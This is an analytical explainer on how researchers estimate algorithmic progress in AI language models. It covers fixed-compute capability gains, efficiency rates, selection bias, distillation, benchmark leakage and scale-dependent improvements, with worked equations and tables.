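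Many open-weight models, which anyone can download, have better compute figures because their developers often publish the size of the model and its dataset. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Only these active parameters count towards training compute. Each model has 30 to 40 billion active parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying active parameters by tokens and by six gives roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for each model.

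Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* lists an ECI score of 132 for DeepSeek-V3, and its *Kimi K2* lists 141 for Kimi K2. A gain of nine points in six and a half months is about 17 points, or 0.7 capability units, a year.

The main weakness of this comparison is its capability scores, which come from editions of the index about a year apart. The same model's score can differ between editions. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 141 in Epoch AI's comparison with DeepSeek-V3 and 142.7 in its table of record-setting models. Moonshot released a reasoning version of Kimi K2 in November 2025. If the Kimi K2 score of 141 is for that version, the interval is more than ten months and the gain is only about 10 points a year.

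Both pairs date from a period when the whole ECI frontier was rising by about 14 points a year, so it isn't surprising that they mostly show larger gains than the median bucket.

Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI compares models over a much longer period. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, used about the same training compute. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token, so the same compute can train it on almost 50 times as much text.

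The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Ho estimates how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement, based on the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. This gives a compute efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. At k = 0.168, that corresponds to a fixed-compute gain of 0.12 to 0.27 units a year.

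This is lower than the median bucket, perhaps because most of those five years came before the acceleration of 2024. MMLU may also be too easy to show all of the newer model's improvement.

### Fixing capability instead

Ho and colleagues also compare the training compute of models with similar capability. They take a band of capability 0.3 units wide, such as 0.8 to 1.1, and find the first model in that band with a known training compute. They then look for later models in the band that used less compute than any before them. A line through at least three such models shows how quickly the compute requirement fell.

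Ho and colleagues found falls of between 2× and 400× a year across ten score bands, with a median of about 10×. A small shift in the band can change the estimate greatly. Moving it from 1.4–1.7 to 1.3–1.6 raises the estimate from 10× to 300× a year. They consider the method "quite unreliable".

The two medians are at least consistent with each other. If a fixed-compute gain of 0.4 units a year and an efficiency gain of 10× a year describe the same progress, then

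k = 0.4 / ln 10 ≈ 0.17,

which is almost exactly the slope from the LLaMA families. Neither direct method uses that slope, so the match gives it some support. The support is weak because the medians come from different sets of models and both have a wide spread around them.

Aaron Scher's December 2025 analysis for MIRI applies the same approach to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and takes compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of several index scores, Scher fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

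The median line implies the required compute falls by 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, gives about 60×. Considering all the evidence, Scher estimates 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

As a check, Scher compares two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 40-fold a year, though the newer model also reasons at length before answering.

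The average is much higher than the median because a few very steep lines raise it. The steepest, at an index score of 45, implies that compute requirements fall by 30,000× a year. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with, on Epoch AI's figures, about a fourteenth of the compute, a gap too large to come from one week's progress in training efficiency. But when Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model, the weighted average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so Grok 3 does not explain the whole result.

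### How short gaps distort the rate

The comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5 is even more extreme. Ho and colleagues point out that if GPT-5's fivefold compute saving were treated as one month of algorithmic progress, efficiency would be rising by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year.

The upward reading gives a smaller but still implausibly high rate. If algorithmic quality rose every month by GPT-5's lead of 0.41 units, it would rise 4.9 units a year, about nine times as fast as the whole capability frontier has moved.

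The error comes from treating a difference between developers as a change over time. Suppose one developer's methods are always 0.2 units better than another's. Comparing a model from the weaker developer with a later one from the stronger developer overstates the yearly gain by 2.4 units if the models were released a month apart, 0.3 units if eight months apart, and 0.04 units if five years apart.

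For this reason, comparisons within one company, such as that of the two Claude models, are more trustworthy than comparisons between companies over the same period. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b has the further advantage of spanning five years.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher calls the fall in compute needed to repeat an existing result *catch-up* progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress might be faster for several reasons. The first developer to reach a capability may use far more compute than necessary, either to get there early or because nobody yet knows a more efficient method. Later developers know that the result is possible and often have some idea how to achieve it. They can also use distillation, which doesn't help the leader in the same way.

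Efficiency gains could instead be larger at the frontier than for developers catching up. If older methods benefit less and less from extra compute at the frontier, developers there would need an enormous increase in compute to match the gains from a better method.

Catch-up also affects most of the equal-compute buckets. A developer who trained a model with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could learn from models trained with more than a hundred times as much compute, so the gain in that bucket partly reflects how quickly knowledge spreads from larger models to smaller ones. If governments capped training compute, developers training at the cap would have no larger models to learn from.

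The buckets near the top of the range are therefore more relevant to a cap. The top two have too little data, but the next three, from 10^25.25 to 10^25.45 FLOP, are close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. These three give 0.2 to 0.4 units a year, centred on the two-step estimate of 0.3. Some leading reasoning models have no compute estimate, so these buckets may miss part of the recent gain.

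### Progress with little growth in training compute

OpenAI's releases in 2025 help test Ho's claim that capabilities have recently risen without much growth in training compute. With GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI tried to improve on GPT-4 mainly through scale. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Epoch AI lists a figure only about three times GPT-4's, but inferred it from benchmark scores.

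GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and GPT-4 scores 1.60. At k = 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute would account for 0.39 of the 0.49-unit difference, leaving 0.10 for almost two years of better methods. A threefold increase would leave 0.30. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* also finds that added compute explains most of the improvement. It uses eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to predict GPT-4.5's performance from its compute, and GPT-4.5 matches or slightly beats the prediction.

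GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 2.65, another 0.56 units higher, although OpenAI very likely used less training compute for it. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI attributes the improvement to new post-training techniques for reasoning. It estimates that these techniques could reduce the pre-training compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. OpenAI probably lacked the time, data and experiment compute to apply them fully to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

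Competition may have influenced this decision. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and considered this a disaster.

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 gives a more reliable estimate than comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. The rise from GPT-4.5 would amount to about 1.3 units a year, but this is another short gap that gives a misleading rate. GPT-4.5 was a weak starting point for its date because it did not use the new reasoning techniques, which OpenAI already had. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, capability rose by 1.05 units in 2.4 years. GPT-5 probably used at least as much compute as GPT-4, and if GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-5 used less than ten times. At k = 0.168, compute therefore contributed between 0 and 0.39 units. The remaining 0.66 to 1.05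 units amount to a fixed-compute gain of 0.28 to 0.44 units a year.

That range includes both the two-step estimate and the median bucket, and it doesn't require an exact compute figure for GPT-5. But the range also reflects the benefit GPT-5 gets from reasoning longer when it answers.

The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew by about 5× a year over the same period, but the models they produced were not always the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was one of the largest models but did not clearly outperform its competitors.

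A threefold increase over two and a half years is about 1.55× a year. If that is how fast training compute grew for the models that set capability records, the subtraction from the previous section gives

0.55 − 0.168 × ln 1.55 ≈ 0.48 units a year.

This is well above the main estimate of 0.30, which implies compute growth of 4.5× a year. Ho's claim therefore looks right for the leading models of this period, which suggests that the main estimate subtracts too much.

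However, the claim applies only to final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. OpenAI improved its models without a larger final run, but it was also using much more compute for experiments.

The shift to post-training could also keep total training compute low only for a while. Post-training had been a small part of the total, so developers could multiply it several times without adding much to the total. Epoch AI expected this to last not much more than a year, after which further growth in post-training would noticeably increase total compute. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

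Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check that prediction. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate the number of operations in its training run. Inferring training compute from benchmark scores doesn't help either, because a reasoning model's scores also depend on how much compute it uses to answer. Epoch AI does not use that method for reasoning models.

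Compute figures were already missing for some leading models before 2026. According to Epoch AI, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 all set records on the ECI between December 2024 and April 2025, but the 2025 list of large training runs has no compute figure for any of them. Equal-compute comparisons therefore omit some of the most important models from the period when capabilities rose fastest.

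## Selection, hidden compute and benchmark training in release data

Release data would still have problems if compute figures were complete. Developers usually decide how much compute to use for a model after small trial runs have shown them how good their methods are. The amount of compute may therefore be related to algorithmic quality that outsiders can't see, and a statistical fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how this distorts the results.

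### How developers' choices bias the estimates

Whitfill starts from the 2024 study of text prediction and adds a term to its equation for how far each developer is ahead of or behind the others. He works with dataset size and prediction loss, but the same argument applies to training compute and capability:

C = k ln F + gt + u.

Here t is the release date in years, g is the fixed-compute gain, and u is the developer's lead over the average developer at that date. An analyst can observe C, F and t but not u, and so fits the equation without u.

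Let c be the covariance between ln F and u, which is positive if better developers use more compute and negative if they use less. Let s be the yearly rise in ln F, and V the variance in ln F that remains after removing this trend. With enough data, the fit gives

estimated k = k + c/V,

estimated g = g − s(c/V).

Among models released at the same time, the fit can explain differences in capability only through compute, so the estimated slope includes any part of u that correlates with compute. Total yearly progress, ks + g, is the same however it is split between compute growth and better methods, so if the slope is too high, the fit overestimates the contribution of compute growth and underestimates that of better methods.

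Whitfill explains how c could plausibly be either positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because both require strong engineering, and the estimated gain would then be too low. But a company with better algorithms may be able to beat its competitors with a modest dataset and have no reason to pay for a larger one, which would make the estimated gain too high.

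Suppose two developers each release one model this year and one next year. Both quadruple their training compute between releases, the true k is 0.168, and the true fixed-compute gain is 0.30 units a year. The stronger developer's methods add 0.10 units more than the other's at any level of compute.

Quadrupling compute adds 0.168 × ln 4 = 0.233 units. If the stronger developer also uses four times as much compute as the weaker one, its model leads by 0.333 units, and the analyst attributes the whole lead to compute. Each developer improves by 0.533 units over the year, so the analyst subtracts 0.333 and estimates a fixed-compute gain of 0.20 units. If the stronger developer instead uses a quarter as much compute, the weaker developer's model leads by 0.133 units, and the analyst subtracts that and estimates a gain of 0.40 units.

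| Case | k | Fixed-compute gain, units a year | Compute efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× |
| Estimate if the stronger developer uses 4× the compute | 0.240 | 0.20 | 2.3× |
| Estimate if the stronger developer uses a quarter of the compute | 0.096 | 0.40 | 65× |

The fixed-compute gain is wrong by a third in both cases, and the efficiency gain is much further off.

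If the stronger developer's advantage were more than 0.233 units, its smaller model would beat the larger one, making the estimated slope negative and the efficiency gain meaningless. Whitfill rules out such extreme cases when he derives the direction of the bias in the efficiency gain. The fixed-compute gain is too high whenever c is negative, even in these extreme cases.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated data using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set true progress in data efficiency to 45% a year, about half the study's estimate, and gave the models random differences in algorithmic quality. He ran 1,000 simulations for each level of correlation between quality and dataset size. At a correlation of 0.5, the estimated rate of progress was 16.5% a year, and at −0.5 it was 93%. These results depend on how much algorithmic quality varies, which he had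 to assume, and he warns against taking the exact values too seriously.

Whitfill also offers tentative evidence that better algorithms went with smaller datasets, which would make the 2024 study's estimate of β, the exponent relating loss to dataset size, too low. The study estimated β at about 0.04, while controlled experiments that keep the algorithms fixed find about 0.37. The rate of progress is the yearly coefficient divided by β, so a ninefold underestimate of β could mean that the study overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two results could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data.

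In Whitfill's simplified model, selection cannot explain the whole discrepancy. The study's yearly coefficient was roughly 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, and his equations imply it is too high if β is too low. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.37 would reduce the coefficient to 0.036 − 0.33s, where s is now the yearly rise in the logarithm of dataset size. This is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that, so algorithms would have had to get worse over time. Something else must account for much of the gap in β, so the factor of nine is a poor guide to the size of the selection bias.

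### What estimating k within a family solves

Ho and colleagues largely avoid this bias when they estimate k from the LLaMA families. Models in a family share a recipe, so u is the same for all of them and can't be correlated with their compute.

Their least squares regression doesn't have this protection. It gives a lower slope and a higher gain than the two-step method, which follows from Whitfill's argument if developers with better methods used less compute. The result is only weak evidence that they did, because the LLaMA 3.1 family by itself gives an equally low slope.

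Selection can still affect the second step, which tracks algorithmic quality among models that set capability records. A developer can set a record with unusually good methods or with an unusually large run. Suppose the early record-setters had average methods and large runs, while record-setters 2.5 years later had methods 0.2 units better than average. This change would add 0.08 units a year to the estimated gain, even if the average developer's methods improved no faster. An equal change in the opposite direction would lower the estimate by the same amount.

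Meta's slope is also not right for every developer if better recipes benefit more from extra compute, because u then depends on F. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Without such experiments, analysts would need to find an outside influence that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their algorithms.

### Compute that the figures leave out

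Even a correct figure for the final training run can leave out compute that contributed to the model, and the omission can be large. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a saving of about 33-fold, counting only DistilBERT's own run. At k = 0.168, it would raise DistilBERT's algorithmic quality by about 0.59 units, or two years of progress at the main estimate, minus a little for the lost performance.

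But training BERT and DistilBERT together took 103% of BERT's compute, so producing the first student model saved no compute overall. The saving appears when many students learn from the same teacher. With ten students, each one's share of the total is 13% of BERT's compute, about an eightfold saving.

More generally, suppose the uncounted compute is h times the compute in the published figure. If an extra operation is worth the same wherever it is used, the model's algorithmic quality appears too high by

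k ln(1 + h).

If h stays the same from year to year, every model's estimated quality is too high by the same amount, so the estimated yearly gain is unaffected. That gain is overestimated only if uncounted compute grows faster than counted compute.

The compute figures in Aaron Scher's analysis for MIRI mostly cover only pre-training. Scher believes post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models, though some, such as Grok 4, used much more. Leaving out 10% raises apparent algorithmic quality by only 0.016 units. If post-training rose from 10% to 100% of pre-training compute within a year, leaving it out would add 0.10 units to that year's apparent gain, a third of the main estimate.

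Synthetic data can account for larger amounts of uncounted compute. If generating it took ten times as much compute as training the model, the error would be 0.40 units. However, how much of this compute to count is debatable, because a developer can use the same teacher model or dataset for many models.

Scher deliberately keeps distilled models in the analysis. Developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones, so Scher sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models when measuring how quickly others catch up. An exception is when developers can't access the best models. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

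Distillation can raise the capability of smaller models towards that of the best teacher, but it doesn't produce a better model at the largest training budget, because there is no stronger teacher. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.0 and used 10^25 FLOP. At k = 0.168, the same recipe with 10^24 FLOP would give a capability of 1.61. Learning from the larger model could bring the smaller one close to 2.0, a gain of up to 0.39 units at 10^24 FLOP.

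If a family's smaller models learned from its largest one, the curve will also be flatter, so k will appear too low and the fixed-compute gain calculated from it will be too high.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate hardly changed when they included known distilled models, which is consistent with distillation having little effect at the frontier. But this test can't detect the effect of undisclosed distillation.

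A student model can surpass its teacher if the developer also improves it in other ways. OpenAI's o3, which Ho and colleagues think may have learned partly from GPT-4.5, scores 0.42 units higher than GPT-4.5. Imitation can't explain that lead, which probably comes from training on reasoning, but it could still have given o3 a better starting point. In that case, o3's training compute figure leaves out some of the compute behind its score.

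### Practice for the test

Benchmark scores can also rise because developers train models on the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves and consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable.

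One study evaluated 56 base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. At the same pre-training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

They then trained every model on the same practice data before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. Afterwards, the difference between the two groups at equal compute was half a percentage point on each benchmark and not statistically significant.

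The researchers also reproduced the original difference by giving the extra training only to older models. These models then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it.

Further tests suggest that practice with the question format matters more than memorised answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones when the researchers scored them by which answer they assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the text. The newer models did much better when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats.

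This could mean that much of the measured fixed-compute gain comes from practising for tests, but the adjustment also removes some real progress. The mathematics examples come from datasets published in 2023 and 2024, so older models in the experiment get better training data than their developers had. Better data counts as algorithmic progress, and learning to solve mathematical problems is useful outside a benchmark. The experiment covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, most of which predate reasoning models, so it can't show how much of the later frontier gain came from test practice.

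### Comparing publicised and unpublicised benchmarks

Ho and colleagues look for a similar effect in their own data. They assume developers are more likely to optimise for benchmarks whose scores they publicise, so they call a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers has publicly reported a score on it. This group includes SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but not Balrog, a collection of games.

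They use only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unpublicised ones are mostly newer and harder. This leaves nine publicised benchmarks, which they compare with the ten unpublicised ones that have the most model scores. They estimate each model's capability once from each group. They include one benchmark in both groups as an anchor to put the two estimates on the same scale, and repeat the calculation with different anchors.

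On average, models score 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. That is about two and a half months of progress at the overall frontier rate, or five months at the fixed-compute rate. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the benchmarks were randomly divided into two groups 100 times for each anchor. The p-values, which measure how often random groups produce a difference at least this large, range from 0.1 to 0.37, so the difference is not statistically significant.

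Benchmark optimisation may still have an effect, because the test covers only 19 benchmarks and could easily miss a moderate one. A public score is also an imperfect sign of optimisation, since developers may train for benchmarks they never report, and training for a publicised coding test can improve scores on an unpublicised one. Leaked questions could inflate scores in both groups, so comparing the groups would miss some of the inflation.

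The test also measures an average difference between the groups, but the fixed-compute gain depends on how inflation changes over time. If optimisation helped every model equally, the fitted difficulty of the publicised benchmarks would be lower and the yearly gain would stay the same. If the 0.12 units had built up over two years, they would account for 0.06 units a year, or a fifth of the main estimate.

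### Objections to the faster estimates

A commenter objected to Scher's MIRI estimate of 16× to 60× a year, arguing that newer models are more likely to have been optimised for benchmarks and that more test questions leak into training data over time. Scher agreed that both were important limitations.

The commenter also objected that newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training. Scher replied that reasoning training counts as algorithmic progress, as adopting the Transformer did, but accepted that extra inference compute might make the comparison unfair.

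The Artificial Analysis index may also favour newer models, because it includes recent benchmarks and gives considerable weight to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. Few developers were training for agentic tasks in 2023. Scher acknowledges this problem but doubts that older benchmarks would be better, since they no longer reflect how people use AI.

Scher's method is also vulnerable to mistakes in the compute figures because it selects the models that used the least compute. A model whose figure is much too low is likely to set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year, largely because the figures for two models were incorrect. Equal-compute comparisons have a similar weakness, because a model that used more compute than its published figure has an unfair advantage.

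The commenter thought the wide spread of results showed that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that the spread did rule out confidence in any particular number, but that even the lower results were generally above the 3× a year Scher had previously believed. Their forecasts were fairly close. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall roughly 20-fold over the following year, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold. The commenter still thought the benchmark-based measure would overstate real progress.

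### Evidence of leaked tests in 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents evidence that test questions have entered the training data of some recent models. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a new question, then let the models keep writing after answering it. They counted a test item as leaked only if a model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt.

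Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every leaked item wrong:

| Base model | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
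|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first to last among the four models. Comparing it with an older model at equal compute could show a large apparent gain that comes mostly from memorisation. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked problems without having seen them. But it misses leaked problems that a model memorised without reciting them exactly. The other three models' scores change much less, so not every model has leakage on this scale.

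The researchers also tested models on 89 software tasks and on versions of the same tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the changed versions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. This suggests some over-specialisation, although the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

Terminal-Bench, where models complete tasks through a computer's command line, provides more specific evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included apparent rules from the hidden tests, although neither the instructions nor its earlier results contained them. This happened on one task with its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automated judge identified these cases, so the counts may contain errors, but a rise between successive models would inflate a yearly gain.

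Researchers can't yet derive a general correction from these findings. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) points out that there is no standard way to tell how much of a high SWE-bench Verified score comes from general skill, from optimisation for that benchmark or from contamination.

### Which way the errors push

Most of the errors with a known direction make the fixed-compute gain look too high. Selection could bias the estimate in either direction, and missing data on leading models probably makes it too low.

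| Source of error | Effect on the estimated fixed-compute gain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute choices that depend on algorithmic quality | Unknown | Too low if better developers use more compute, too high if they use less; estimating k within families removes most of this |
| Changes in which developers set records | Unknown | Too high if later record-setters have a larger lead in methods than earlier ones |
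| One company's slope applied to others | Unknown | Too high if the true slope is steeper, too low if it is flatter |
| Teacher models and synthetic data | Too high | Requires a growing contribution; distillation matters most well below the largest training budget |
| Undisclosed post-training | Too high | Requires post-training to grow faster than the counted compute |
| Selecting the best models from noisy compute figures | Too high | Mainly affects direct comparisons and trends in the highest b |
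| Missing compute figures for leading models | Probably too low | Leaves some of the strongest reasoning models out of equal-compute comparisons |
| Benchmark training and leaked questions | Too high | Requires newer models to benefit more than older ones |

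## Training experiments and the role of scale

Experiments avoid most of these problems. A researcher who changes one part of a training recipe and keeps the data and compute the same knows what caused the result. But academic groups can usually afford to train only very small models, so their results apply to frontier AI only if an improvement helps a large training run about as much as a small one. That is probably not true of the largest improvements of the past decade.

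### Taking a modern recipe apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues had estimated from text prediction.

Researchers started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

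| Improvement | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

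These gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer" with the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of earlier models. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55× as efficient as the retro one, but they measured 1.33×. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but they measured 7.9×.

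Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. However, the size of the overlap is uncertain. The measured gains come from curves fitted to many training runs, and using individual runs gives 2.7× for the first comparison and 5.9× for the second.

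Published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test contribute further factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These multiply with the earlier gains, bringing the total to about 76× and leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why the gain can grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million to test whether larger runs gain more. They tuned the learning rate for each design, subtracted 1.9 from every loss, and fitted a curve of loss against compute. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove.

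At a remaining loss of 3.4 (the earlier comparison's loss of 5.3 minus 1.9), the Transformer was 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM. At the harder target of 2.5, it was 29× as efficient. The Retro and modern Transformers had almost the same slope, so the gain from the newer components changed little with scale. The optimizer also made little difference to the slope.

The reason for the growing gain is a difference in exponents. Suppose that an LSTM trained with compute F has a remaining loss of P F^(−p), and a Transformer has a remaining loss of Q F^(−q). The design with the larger exponent improves faster as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with F, an LSTM needs a larger amount of compute F′ such that

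P F′^(−p) = Q F^(−q).

Solving for F′ and dividing by F gives the compute efficiency gain:

F′/F = (P/Q)^(1/p) × F^(q/p − 1).

If p and q are equal, F drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain keeps growing with F.

The fitted values are P = 39.7 and p = 0.067 for the LSTM, and Q = 74.9 and q = 0.089 for the Retro Transformer. The exponent on F is therefore about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the efficiency gain. The following table uses these rounded values, and everything beyond about 10^18 FLOP is extrapolation.

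| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute efficiency gain | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14× | 5.26 | 4.72 | 0.54 |
| 10^18 | 62× | 4.37 | 3.77 | 0.60 |
| 10^20 | 280× | 3.71 | 3.14 | 0.57 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1,400× | 3.21 | 2.71 | 0.50 |

The efficiency gain rises a hundredfold, but the difference in loss at fixed compute stays between 0.5 and 0.6. Loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so the LSTM needs far more extra compute to make up the same difference at a large scale. These experiments don't measure how loss relates to capability, so they don't show whether the capability gain would be equally steady.

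### The Chinchilla correction

Another improvement, a better balance between model size and training data, depends on scale for a different reason. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase model size and data about equally.

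Gundlach and colleagues assume Hoffmann's scaling law is correct and use it to calculate the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule. They then find how much compute a Chinchilla-style model would need to reach the same loss. With a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their formulas give roughly 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, and 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under Chinchilla's.

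Kaplan's rule and the newer rule perform almost equally well around 10^18 FLOP. The newer rule is about 1.2× as efficient at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18× at 10^24. Kaplan's rule wastes a larger share of compute as runs grow, but a developer can correct this error only once. It is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, so the actual historical gain could be smaller.

### Where the estimate of 3,360× comes from

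Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023. Extrapolated to that level, their curves give a gain of 352× from the change from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule. The Chinchilla correction multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else, which they treat as independent of scale, multiplies it by another 2.6. The product of the unrounded factors is 3,360×.

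To divide up the total, they take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88.

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the estimated progress. The total is an efficiency gain of 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8× in the earlier statistical estimate. The remaining gap is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, untested improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

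These figures are from the current version of the paper and differ from those in earlier commentary. Epoch AI reported efficiency gains of 6.3× and 26× at two compute levels and a total of more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP. Extending the current curves to 10^23 FLOP would only roughly double the 3,360× figure, so most of the difference between versions must come from changes to the estimates.

### What would happen under a frozen budget

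If every developer had been limited to 10^18 FLOP since 2012, switching from LSTMs to Transformers would have given the one-time 62-fold gain in the table. With the 2.6× gain from other improvements, the total would be about 160× in 11 years, or 1.6× a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis based on the earlier version of the paper, gives a similar total of 155× at this compute level.

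The switch from LSTMs to Transformers looks like continuing progress when the training budget keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues assume that training compute grew 4.1× a year. At that rate, the Transformer's efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, every year, even if nobody discovered anything after the Transformer. The gain would stop growing if the budget were frozen.

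The fixed-compute gain can contain the same illusion. If a new recipe raises the scaling slope from k₁ to k₂ and an analyst continues to use k₁, the measured algorithmic quality of later models rises every year by

(k₂ − k₁) ln G,

where G is the yearly growth in training compute. With k₁ = 0.168, k₂ = 0.20 and G = 4.5, this is about 0.05 capability units a year that would disappear if compute stopped growing.

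The main estimate of 0.30 units a year doesn't include any such illusion from the switch to Transformers. Its slope comes from the LLaMA models, which are already Transformers, and it measures progress among other recent models. Only a change in slope since then would distort it. Scale dependence also can't explain why capabilities kept rising when training compute hardly grew. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely reason.

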